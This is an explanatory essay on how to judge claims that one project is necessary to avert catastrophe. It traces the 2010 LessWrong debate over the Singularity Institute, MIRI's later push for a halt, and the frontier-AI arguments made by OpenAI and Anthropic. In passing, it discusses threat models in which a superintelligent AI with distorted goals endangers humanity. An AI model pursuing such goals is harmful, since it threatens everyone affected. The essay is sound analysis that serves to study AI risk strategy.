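# Does the world's survival depend on one research programme? How to assess claims that a project is uniquely necessary

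## What does it mean to say that survival depends on one project?

A necessity claim is the claim that humanity will not avert a catastrophe unless a particular project does its work. The best-documented case concerns the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American research charity that worked on making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe when very few others did. A current case concerns the companies that build today's most capable AI systems. Such claims can influence where people put their money and which careers they choose, and a group that believes one about itself may feel entitled to do things it would condemn in anyone else.

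The catastrophe in question is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a permanent worldwide tyranny, even if it left billions of people alive.

People who argue about these claims often misunderstand each other, because "we are trying to save the world" can mean several different things.

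### Four statements

A supporter of some project might mean any of these:

- An extra dollar does more good at this project than anywhere else.
- The project's work makes a large difference to humanity's chances.
- Humanity will not avoid catastrophe unless the project does its work.
- Humanity will not avoid catastrophe unless the project does its work, and no other project is necessary in that way.

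Whether a project is the best use of an extra dollar is a separate question from whether survival depends on it. Tan (2022), in *Shallow Report on Asteroids*, estimated that lobbying governments for asteroid defence saves 1,352 years of healthy life per 100,000 dollars, roughly twice what a top charity on the list of the evaluator GiveWell achieves. Tan had expected a very low figure, partly because the problem was already getting attention. NASA had just flown its DART mission, which crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to test whether the impact would shift the asteroid's orbit. So on this estimate, a donor does well by giving to a cause that would continue without the gift. Conversely, if survival depended on a telescope survey that NASA had already fully funded, the survey would be necessary but a further donation to it would achieve nothing.

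When people call a project important, they are usually making a claim about its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 8 billion lives is worth 8 million lives in expectation. A project can therefore be enormously important even if it will almost certainly make no difference.

Whether a project is necessary depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it. If a lifeguard rescues a drowning swimmer whom a colleague was about to reach, the rescue has almost no counterfactual impact. Survival can depend on several projects at once. Suppose an asteroid is on course to wipe out humanity. One team runs the telescope that can spot it, another computes its orbit, and a third flies the rocket that can push it aside.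 If nobody else can do any of these jobs, each team is necessary, because the asteroid hits if any one of them is missing. Each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 8 billion lives. The claims add up to 24 billion, three times the number of people there are to save, because counterfactual impacts don't divide up a fixed total the way shares of credit do. A donor who hears only from the telescope team could easily conclude that survival depends on the telescope alone.

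If the rocket team has a rival with its own rocket, and each rocket independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, neither team is necessary any longer. Yet the second rocket cuts the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, which saves about 720 million lives in expectation. Supporters who call their project necessary rather than important are claiming much more than they need to justify funding it.

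A job can also be necessary without any particular worker being necessary. multifoliaterose's *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, set off a long discussion about whether anyone at the Singularity Institute could reasonably think their own work so important. One commenter wrote that they had very little chance of getting a couch down the stairs alone, but a fairly good chance with a friend. In this example a second person is necessary, but that particular friend isn't if a neighbour is home to help instead.

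Writing on the subject mixes these statements freely. *So You Want to Save the World*, a post now marked as very out of date, told readers that "we need to solve a particular set of technical problems" before machines overtake human intelligence, and that the best way for most people to save the world was to donate to an organisation working on those problems. The first is a claim that a kind of work is necessary. The second is about donations, and its wording, "an organization", allows for more than one. Neither means that humanity's survival depends on a single institute, though a hasty reader could infer this from the two together.

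### What has to be true

A participant in the LessWrong discussion laid out the reasoning in steps. "Person X" might conclude that their work matters more than most people's for these reasons: (1) the world is in danger, and saving it would matter more than most other things; (2) "friendly AI", meaning an AI with goals that are good for humanity, is possible; (3) creating it would help to save the world; (4) X's work contributes to creating it; and (5) most people's work does not help to save the world. Only the fourth step is about X, so the participant argued that a defect in X's character cannot make the other steps false.

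That is right about whether the claims are true, but less so about the evidence for them. Outsiders often learn of a danger from the people who propose to avert it. If those people would lose standing or funding if the danger turned out to be imaginary, their word is weaker evidence that it is real. An outsider with little else to go on should then also be less sure of the steps about the world.

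The steps also stop short of necessity. They only get X as far as being important. JRMayne, another participant, replied by listing what was missing: X also believes that no other people can do the work, and that only this project is likely to save the world. Someone else objected that the argument persuades only those who already think that the world is doomed without friendly AI and that direct research on it is the only significant contribution anyone can make. *The Importance of Self-Doubt* and its replies never quite assemble the full list, but a necessity claim that anyone should act on needs six premises:

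1. The danger is real and near enough.
2. People can avert it.
3. Only one kind of work averts it.
4. Only this group will do that work in time.
5. The group can succeed.
6. The group's work does not add to the danger.

The premises must all be true together, so the whole claim can't be more probable than the least probable premise. The sentence "humanity will not avert the catastrophe unless the project does its work" can be literally true without all of them. If nothing can avert the catastrophe, the sentence is true, but it would be just as true with any unrelated activity in place of the project. Premises 2 and 5 rule out this case.

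Different kinds of evidence bear on the six, and a group may have plenty for one and none for the next.

Physical records and known mechanisms can show whether a danger is real, but judging whether it is near enough requires forecasts. Asteroids are the clearest example of a danger that is real but unlikely to strike soon. Asa Palley of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business points out that one impact caused the extinction of 75 per cent of the species then on Earth, including all the dinosaurs that were not birds. The chance of another like it in our lifetimes is tiny. Boslough (2016), a physicist who studies impacts, told an audience that people don't have to worry about an "extinction-class" asteroid 10 kilometres across, because astronomers have been surveying the sky for objects that cross Earth's path.

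The best evidence that people can avert a danger is a trial on a small or harmless instance of it, such as crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid that threatens nobody. An untested design is weaker evidence, but for some dangers it is the only evidence we have.

To show that only one kind of work will do, a group has to rule out the alternatives, including those that nobody has thought of yet, which is hard to do honestly. The case that asteroid detection is necessary is quite strong, since nobody can deflect an asteroid that nobody has seen. The case for any particular way of getting a telescope built is quite weak, because there is more than one. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in its review of asteroid detection, compared paying for a telescope directly with lobbying governments to fund one, and could not tell which was more likely to succeed. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant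 suggested that the most likely routes to friendly AI might involve enhancing human intelligence or copying human minds into computers, in which case people in those fields would be contributing more than people whose stated aim was friendly AI. The same participant added that any successful attempt would draw on many philosophical and technical results from people who had no such aim.

The obvious evidence for the premise that only this group will do the work in time is a count of who else is working on the problem. Open Philanthropy's review has a section headed "Who else is working on this?", and its entries include the US Congress, which in 1998 set a goal of finding and tracking 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, told his critics in 2010 that practically nobody was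 working on problems like a theory of decision-making for agents that can alter themselves, and that they should blame the world for that and not him. This may well have been fair in 2010, but the premise covers every year until the danger arrives, and others may start work in the meantime, some of them because the first group warned of the danger. The premise depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work in time, and a count taken on one date is only a rough guide to that.

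The timing of the danger also affects the premises in opposite ways. The further off the danger is, the longer others have to take up the work, and the harder it is to believe that only one group will. A closer danger makes that premise more plausible, but it also makes it harder to believe that a small group can finish the job in time.

To judge whether a group can succeed, one can look at its record on smaller problems of the same type and at the records of similar groups. The B612 Foundation, an American charity, planned to launch a space telescope to hunt for asteroids, and Open Philanthropy noted that no private body had ever launched a deep-space satellite. The lack of precedent was a reason for donors to ask questions, though it didn't show that B612 would fail. A necessary project must also succeed to be decisive, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. If the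 only rocket that could deflect the asteroid misses, the rocket was necessary but not decisive, because the asteroid would have hit without it too.

The premise about adding to the danger is the easiest to forget, because the people best placed to check it are fond of the project. A method for pushing asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. The participant who laid out the steps about person X was doing friendly AI research, and worried that its tools might make it relatively easy for somebody to build an AI with arbitrary goals. On this view, a published theory of human preferences could enable mass destruction.

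### The asteroid comparison

Another commenter in the 2010 discussion asked what people would think if Yudkowsky had been the main driving force behind protecting Earth from asteroids. The commenter argued that he could then say he was trying to save the world without anyone looking at him askance, because impacts have caused mass extinctions before and nobody can challenge the basis of the claim. The case for Friendly AI, by contrast, rested on "a large house of inferential cards". Yudkowsky was saving the world only if several other things were true, and the commenter wanted the forum to argue about those things rather than his personality. The commenter guessed that the weakest of them was the feasibility of strong AI, a doubt that has become much weaker in the sixteen years since.

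The difference is partly in what people can check. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering its specific evidence. Before astronomers compute a new asteroid's orbit, for example, they should think it very unlikely to hit Earth soon, because almost none do. That prior comes from the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, here by counting craters and past discoveries. The inside view means judging a case by its own details, here the asteroid's path. Astronomers can use each view to correct the other. There is no such record for machines more intelligent than people, and people disagree about which past events resemble their arrival. The argument therefore relies heavily on the inside view, and outsiders who can't follow the details have little else to judge it by.

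"I'm trying to save the world" is a fairly modest thing for an asteroid expert to say, because listeners take it as a claim that the work is important. A claim that one project is necessary would be much harder to defend. The Economist's *Defenders of the Earth* (2013) described a field in which NASA was already searching, the European Space Agency had just opened a centre to help scientists share data, and B612 was raising money for its telescope. Much remained to be done. NASA's search would take decades more at the rate of the time, and that February an asteroid less than 20 metres across had exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia with the force of a medium-sized atom bomb. But if the head of B612 had announced that humanity would perish unless his foundation's telescope flew, people would still have been sceptical, because proof that the danger is real doesn't show that only one group will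 deal with it.

A long chain of premises doesn't count against a claim merely because it is long. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has estimated the risk from advanced AI by listing the things that must all happen for it to end in catastrophe and multiplying their probabilities. In an online exchange about this method, one critic objected that it treats safety as the default and then lists what needs to go wrong. A pseudonymous contributor, violet hour, answered that nobody had successfully argued for treating disaster as the default either.

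This disagreement mainly affects the premise about danger in a necessity claim. Someone who thinks that disaster comes by default can accept that the danger is real without a long argument, but still needs reasons to believe that one kind of work averts it and that only one group will do that work. The premise about success becomes harder to defend. If many separate things can each cause the catastrophe, someone has to block all of them, which makes it more likely that several projects are necessary rather than just one.

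## What did the Singularity Institute claim, and what became of the claim?

The Singularity Institute's basic claims were the kind any charity might make. In 2010 multifoliaterose, then a graduate student in pure mathematics, set out two of them. One was that an organisation with the institute's resources could best prevent existential catastrophe by promoting research on friendly AI, working against unsafe AI and encouraging rational thought. The other was that donors who wanted to reduce existential risk would get the most for their money by giving to the institute. Someone could accept both and still expect humanity to survive if the institute closed. The dispute started over a remark Yudkowsky had made on video, which sounded like a much stronger claim.

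### The meteorite remark

Yudkowsky described what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would become responsible for "seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff, a researcher who worked with Yudkowsky, would have the job of recognising "another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up" who could take over the project. Yudkowsky added that he didn't currently know of anyone else who could.

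It isn't clear what "that" refers to. He may have meant that nobody except Herreshoff could spot a successor, or that he knew nobody who could succeed him. Even the second reading covers only the people he knew at the time, and he plainly thought a successor might turn up. But on either reading he assumed that responsibility for the planet's safety lay with a few people at one small charity, which is what listeners noticed.

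### Two charges

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose argued that remarks like this make an existential catastrophe more likely. When people hear a claim they find hard to believe from someone who campaigns against existential risk, they think less of the speaker and then of the subject, especially if they suspect the speaker is seeking status. multifoliaterose compared this to LessWrong's voting system, with listeners silently voting down the whole cause. Other people, who may never have heard the remark, stay away because they don't want to be associated with it.

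This argument works even if the remark was true, because outsiders could not verify that Yudkowsky's work was worth more than almost anyone else's. It therefore challenges the sixth premise of a necessity claim, that the group's work does not add to the danger. multifoliaterose concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk and that a donation to the institute could be expected to do harm. multifoliaterose added that even donors who thought the institute did good on balance should withhold their money, and offer it on condition that the staff took great care not to make claims that people would find hard to believe.

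The evidence for all this was thin. multifoliaterose had met many clever people in graduate school, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe his claims. But these were one person's acquaintances, and we can't tell how many would otherwise have taken up the subject. multifoliaterose also did not count the people Yudkowsky's writing had drawn in. Carl Shulman, a researcher connected with the institute, accepted that it had done the cause some harm but thought its overall effect was positive.

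As multifoliaterose understood him, Vassar replied that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting, though multifoliaterose allowed that this might be a misunderstanding. If Vassar did think so, the belief was convenient. A group that dismisses the people it repels will keep finding that hardly anyone else does the work, and may take this as proof of how much the world needs the group.

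A commenter called JRMayne took Yudkowsky to be saying that he was the most important person in human history, and would not donate even if Yudkowsky stopped saying such things, because he would still be thinking them. JRMayne compared this to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a machine drives people mad by showing them their place in the universe, until Zaphod Beeblebrox goes in and learns that he is the most important person of all. Yudkowsky might be Zaphod, JRMayne wrote, but the odds were heavily against it. JRMayne expected progress in AI to come gradually, from a large group of clever and hard-working people at "Google or someone similar". This was a good forecast of where progress would come from, but it left open who would make powerful AI safe.

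Another participant complained that readers now believed Yudkowsky had made a claim to supreme importance, when multifoliaterose had said only that others could easily construe his words that way.

In *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, multifoliaterose explained such beliefs by arguing that people enjoy thinking well of themselves and so interpret new information in whatever way flatters them most. multifoliaterose knew this from experience, having believed in high school that a God had planned for them to save the human race. They suggested that people take pride in doubting themselves, so that when they face an unwelcome fact, they can at least take comfort in having faced it.

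multifoliaterose's main evidence that Yudkowsky had fallen into the same trap was Yudkowsky's silence. Yudkowsky had answered JRMayne without disputing the view that JRMayne attributed to him, and he did not reply when multifoliaterose invited him to disown it. Someone objected by asking whether Barack Obama also had to prove that he was not a Muslim every time somebody asserted that he was. A donor who had once been a visiting fellow at the institute explained the silence by saying that everyone there had been busy with its annual conference and the academic workshop afterward. multifoliaterose soon added a correction, saying that a reader had pointed out an earlier post in which Yudkowsky expressed doubts about his own abilities, and that this made the accusation much less likely to be true.

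A reader who had once shared the institute's outlook gave better evidence that the temptation is real. The belief had appealed to this reader above all because it made an AI researcher "not just a hero, but a superhero", who might save the world almost single-handed. Its appeal, like a financial stake in the danger being real, makes the believer's confidence weaker evidence, though the belief could still be true.

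### How large a claim is sane?

One participant asked whether anyone was ever allowed to believe they were saving the world. JRMayne answered with a scale that applied to any large danger, such as an asteroid or an epidemic.

The person at the modest end says that their project may have a massive effect on society. They think their chance of being a key figure in it is remote, given the fine minds at Google or the US Centers for Disease Control, but that it is worth trying. JRMayne called this person probably sane, even if misguided.

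Further up, the speaker claims to be the greatest mind in the field but sees only "some real possibility" of being the critical person, because many other clever people are involved and the danger may never arrive. JRMayne called this claim possibly sane.

At the deluded end, speakers claim that they will save a near-infinite number of universes and that probably nobody else can. They claim that even people with better credentials, greater intelligence and more ability can't do this work.

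The deluded speaker differs from the sane ones in being certain that only this group will do the work in time. JRMayne could tolerate very strong beliefs about the danger and about the speaker's talent. JRMayne had asteroids and nuclear war in mind from the start, and the possibly sane speaker already claims to be the greatest mind in the field.

The scale is a good guide to how other people will react to a claim, but a weaker test of whether the claim is true, because occasionally someone really is the only person working on a problem. Yudkowsky made roughly this objection to critics who ruled out a conclusion because of the type of person who reaches it.

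### What Yudkowsky and his defenders said

Yudkowsky only partly denied holding the extreme view. When someone put three statements to him, he wrote that he certainly did not assign a probability as high as 70 per cent to all three being true. This gives only an upper limit. Someone who thought it 50 per cent likely that they alone could save the world could have written the same sentence, and would still be making an astonishing claim.

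Elsewhere in the thread he wrote more directly that success was "not assured" and that he did not regard himself as the protagonist, because the world has no plot. His wording was "I also disclaim that I do not believe myself to be the protagonist", and several comments on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* debated whether the double negative reversed his meaning. He also saw "a certain humor" in the charge that his delusions about his own importance were terrible because they might destroy the world. He had a point, because if his errors could really doom humanity, he was about as important as his critics accused him of believing.

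The best defence came from a commenter who didn't think Yudkowsky considered himself irreplaceable. As this commenter understood him, any sufficiently intelligent AI not built to be friendly threatened humanity's existence, and the only practical protection was to build a friendly one first. The institute didn't have to be the team that built it, and might not be up to the task, and Yudkowsky didn't have to be the team's most important member. If his death doomed the world, it would be because nobody else had tried, not because nobody else could. The same commenter had no doubt that Yudkowsky thought highly of himself, and recalled that he once told Aubrey de Grey, who works on curing ageing, that he could solve all of Earth's emergency problems first.

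The former visiting fellow read the meteorite remark in a similar way. A successor would need a rare ability and a rare desire to spend a lifetime on this research, and very few people have both. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that others were at least as able as he was. Vassar's skills lay outside the design of friendly AI, so naming him as the person who would take responsibility made most sense if Yudkowsky was talking about commitment.

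These defences replace a claim about talent with a claim about neglect, which is easier for an outsider to check but weaker, because neglect can end. A participant who did friendly AI research expected Yudkowsky's and the institute's explanations of the problem to attract other people, whose contributions would be more significant. Someone else relayed Shulman's point that if the work is necessary, people will probably do it once it becomes urgent. In that case, if Yudkowsky had died in 2010, his death would have delayed the work, perhaps by a long time, but would not have doomed the world.

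Yudkowsky and multifoliaterose disagreed less than they seemed to. multifoliaterose put Yudkowsky's chance of playing a critical role in a successful friendly AI project below one in a billion, but also thought that people working on the problem could credibly rate their work above that of 99.99 per cent of the population. They could not credibly claim to matter more than anyone who had ever lived, and multifoliaterose suggested that Yudkowsky could easily avoid giving that impression by mentioning the circumstances in which he would not be so important. A billionaire might put most of a fortune into friendly AI research, a dozen brilliant academics might take it up, or another approach, such as copying human brains into computers, might prove far more cost-effective. Yudkowsky replied, with some exasperation, that if he thought copying brains was far more effective, he would be promoting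 that.

Another reader doubted that careful wording could solve the problem. If a project is extremely important and very few people work on it, some readers will always take a plain statement of both facts to mean "this guy thinks he's one of the most important people in the world". The only way to prevent this would be to play down the project, which might do more harm than the bad impression.

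In February 2014 multifoliaterose added notes to both posts. According to the notes, the first post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, and its concerns were legitimate but less important than multifoliaterose had thought, while the second post had needlessly negative connotations. multifoliaterose ended both notes by stating that the institute, by then renamed MIRI, had changed substantially since 2010 and that the criticisms no longer applied. The notes do not specify which changes made the difference, but a conversation MIRI's leaders had held with some friendly critics shows how they saw their role by then.

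### "MIRI's basement"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, called the meeting in 2013. He opened by admitting that he, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, although he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, were also at the meeting. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, spoke for MIRI.

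In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky justifies MIRI's work by pointing to others' neglect of the problem, as his defenders had. Civilisation did not seem to be handling it on its own and he didn't expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". The work didn't necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it did have to happen in a project that had cared about safety from the beginning, and cared far more than any AI project he could then see. He had never had much hope of approaching an unrelated project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe.

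Yudkowsky no longer required MIRI itself to build the AI, if he ever had. In practice this made very little difference, since no existing AI project met his standard.

One of Muehlhauser's reasons was that MIRI needed to start making technical progress "since no one else will", but he put more weight on others, such as technical research attracting stronger thinkers and more interest from academics. He also mentioned that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy, building a community and training people to reason well, and that other groups, including the Center for Applied Rationality and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, now did these jobs. Other groups had taken over most of the institute's former work within a few years, which is evidence that this work was replaceable, although the Center for Applied Rationality had itself grown out of the institute. MIRI then moved to the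 part that nobody else was doing. This is a sensible way for a charity to choose its work, but it also means that MIRI's leaders would find their current work neglected at almost any date, however many of their earlier tasks other people had taken over.

The participants disagreed mostly about the third premise, that only one kind of work averts the danger. Yudkowsky held that engineers must design an AI for safety from the ground up. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later they can add safety measures when building an AI. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system into a friendly AI if Google had built it using statistical learning that nobody fully understood, and it was as good as the human visual cortex.

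He was basically happy to accept this if the system only formed beliefs about the world by a well-understood algorithm. He objected to using it for components that choose actions, and above all for components that can rewrite the AI's own code, because one mistake there could permanently distort what the AI was trying to do. Testing would not catch the mistake. If you draw a thousand balls from a barrel without finding a bad one, he said in effect, you can trust the next ball from the same barrel. But a real-world run after ten thousand simulated ones is like a draw from a different barrel, and an AI far more intelligent than people would face conditions that no earlier test had covered.

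Steinhardt thought this underestimated ordinary engineering. A system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before, with no check on its robustness, would be unsafe, but it also wouldn't work very well, so its builders would have to fix it even if they weren't concerned about safety.

If Steinhardt was right, companies would do much of the safety work while making useful products, and MIRI was far from necessary. Yudkowsky thought they would do almost none of the part that mattered. How replaceable MIRI was therefore depended on a technical question that nobody in the room could settle. Both could have been partly right, since a company might fix every fault that annoys its customers and leave those that appear only when a system is powerful enough to do serious harm.

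Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to human-level AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is very different from what a designer would build with safety in mind from the start. The industry did go on to rely on machine learning, which was very bad news for anyone who shared Yudkowsky's view of how to make AI safe.

### From research to a halt

In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the main research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. At least for that programme, they had given up on the fifth premise, that the group can succeed.

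On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". Despite the date, most of it reads as sincere. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making advanced AI safe, but that people should still try to improve its chances of survival. He proposed measuring "dignity" by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that every doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising humanity's chances from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000 earns as much dignity as raising them from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, although the second change saves roughly 800 times as many lives in expectation. The measure gives people who expect failure a reason to keep working. Yudkowsky thought that no project then under way, including MIRI's, was likely to save the world.

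A year later, Yudkowsky pointed to governments instead. After his 2023 TED talk, the host asked whether anything was justifiable to stop the outcomes he feared. Yudkowsky answered that it would take "state actors" and international agreements, which ultimately rest on force. He said that he had not proposed that individuals use violence, and that the decisive argument against it was that it would not work.

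MIRI made this its official strategy in January 2024. It put policy first, communication second and research third, and its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people until humanity understands far better how to make it safe. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case to the general public. The title's warning applies to everyone who might build such an AI with anything like today's methods and understanding, including MIRI. In 2010 the institute's supporters had hoped that it would help to build a superintelligent machine before anyone careless did, but by 2025 Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, was arguing that nobody should build one.

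MIRI's leaders have held the first premise throughout, but they are now more confident of it and expect the danger sooner. They also still hold the second, that people can avert the danger, but now chiefly by deciding not to build something. They still hold the third, that only one kind of work will do, but they now think that work is a halt rather than research on friendly AI.

The fourth premise, that only this group will do the work in time, most offended people in 2010. It is much weaker under the new strategy, because only governments can impose a halt. MIRI could still be necessary if nobody else would persuade them to, but others were already trying. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another charity concerned with AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too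 little, so MIRI may still be unusual in how much it demands.

Even if a halt can avert the catastrophe, MIRI would argue that the friendly AI research it set out to do is still necessary, because somebody will eventually have to learn how to build such machines safely unless the halt lasts for ever. However, MIRI no longer expects to finish that research.

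## Do AI companies argue that their own work is necessary?

MIRI's leaders came to believe that nobody should build a superintelligent machine, but several companies are now trying to build one. Some of the people who run these companies worry about the same catastrophe, but argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful developers to lead. In their own documents, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, mostly claim that a certain kind of institution is necessary and that they themselves are useful. Listeners can easily mistake the argument about careful developers for a claim that a particular company is necessary.

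### What the two companies have claimed

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company. Its founders wrote that nobody could predict when AI would reach human level, but that when it did, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They hoped to turn OpenAI into such an institution, but their wording doesn't rule out another institution filling that role.

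The founders offered a reason to trust them: a non-profit doesn't need to earn a financial return. That reason no longer holds, because OpenAI has since restructured as a for-profit business. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. The word is also missing from the copy of the founding statement on OpenAI's website, in which the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as possible". The press release that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the announcement had "as is possible safely" instead.

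OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this outcome. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that OpenAI itself was necessary. The Charter also made an unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's stated reason was that a race in the last stages of development might leave no time for safety precautions.

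OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is a claim about what OpenAI needs to be effective, and it leaves open whether the world needs OpenAI.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to the Financial Times journalist Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, they believed that AI needed a more responsible steward than OpenAI. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's fullest account of its bet, comes closer to claiming that its work is necessary. Anthropic explains there that it exists in large part because safety research on "frontier" systems, the most capable of their day, is necessary and requires an institution that can work with large models and also prioritises safety. Again, other institutions could also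 fit this description, and Anthropic wanted a wide range of public and private bodies to support safety research.

Anthropic also wrote that its own importance depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which it did not claim to know. If it is easy, much less depends on what Anthropic does. If it is hard but possible, Anthropic's main contribution is to identify the dangers and to find and spread safer ways of training AI. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic's role is to gather evidence of that and warn people, so that the world's institutions can prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. Anthropic might matter a great deal in the last two cases, but it doesn't claim in either that humanity is lost without it.

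More recent statements are at least as modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic was founded on the thinking that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist". Altman (2026), writing on behalf of OpenAI, which he runs, was more modest still in *Our principles*: "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone."

### The argument in steps

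No single document contains the whole argument, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI before long, whether or not we take part.
2. The size of the danger depends on how its builders go about it.
3. A developer can do much more to reduce the danger from the frontier than from behind it.
4. We are more careful than whoever would otherwise take our place, and will stay so under commercial pressure.
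5. Our care reduces the danger by more than our competing adds to it.

If all five are true, the world is safer with the company at the frontier than without it.

Amodei gave the first premise prominence in a January 2026 essay, calling what lies ahead "both turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He uses the second to answer people who think building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the chance very small by choosing well. The third appears in OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's account of its bet, and the fourth is why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Anthropic has acknowledged the difficulty in the fifth, writing that it must make every effort to avoid research "motivated" by safety that speeds up the release of dangerous technology.

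This becomes a necessity claim only if the company also argues that no other careful developer would do the work and that humanity can't avoid catastrophe unless somebody does. People assume both without noticing when they imagine only two futures, one in which this company leads and one in which a reckless company does.

Even the modest conclusion depends on whether a company reduces risk more than it adds to it, which is hard to judge. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent without a certain careful company. Its research and good example cut the risk by a quarter, to 15 per cent. But its competition also makes everyone hurry, and the lost time raises the risk by half, to 22.5 per cent. Humanity would then be worse off because the company exists, however careful it is and however good its research. The company would avoid increasing the overall risk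 only if the hurry raised it from 15 per cent by no more than a third.

### Anyone can make the argument

Any developer can make this argument about itself. Anthropic's founders made it against OpenAI, whose own founders had made a version of it six years earlier. Two companies can both be right that the world is better off with them in it if a more reckless third would replace either one, but at most one can be right that it should lead.

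A careless company would also have good reason to make this argument, so an outsider learns very little from it about which companies are careful. The money involved makes this worse. Murgia reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and hoping for valuations above 1 trillion dollars. In *Anthropic*, an early criticism of the company's account of its bet, Matuschak complained that the account didn't discuss incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to speed up, and a company that says it will resist ought to explain how. Anthropic conceded in its account that its work on AI might bias its expectations of rapid progress, but it didn't mention that it might also be biased about its own carefulness.

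In the blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) defended the companies against the charge that their warnings are a ploy to raise their share prices. He pointed out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without ties to the industry are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. These points are good evidence that the leaders are sincere and that the danger deserves attention. They don't support the fourth premise, because people can be sincere about a danger and mistaken about how well they are handling it.

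Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, thought neither was behaving responsibly. Kim recounts in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his stock options vested, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". This is one person's judgement, but he could compare the companies from the inside, and he gave up money to leave.

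A company can give outsiders better evidence by making promises that a careless rival would be unwilling to match. OpenAI's promise to stop competing looked like such a promise, although the Charter didn't name anyone outside the company to judge whether another project was safety-conscious or close to success. Altman's principles of April 2026 don't include the promise. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, though the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June. Collaborating is a much smaller sacrifice than ceasing to compete. But the old promise best suited a race with one project clearly ahead, and it gave little guidance for a race with several companies close to success at about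 the same time.

Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This is an argument against letting any single developer, even a careful one, get far ahead.

### Does joining the race speed it up?

A company that enters the field because others will build AI anyway gives those others another competitor, and so another reason to hurry. The premise that others will build AI anyway may be true for each company separately, because the rest would carry on if one dropped out, but that doesn't make it true for all of them together. If every leading developer is at the frontier mainly because the others are, then AI will arrive on its present schedule partly because each of them believes it will.

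Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

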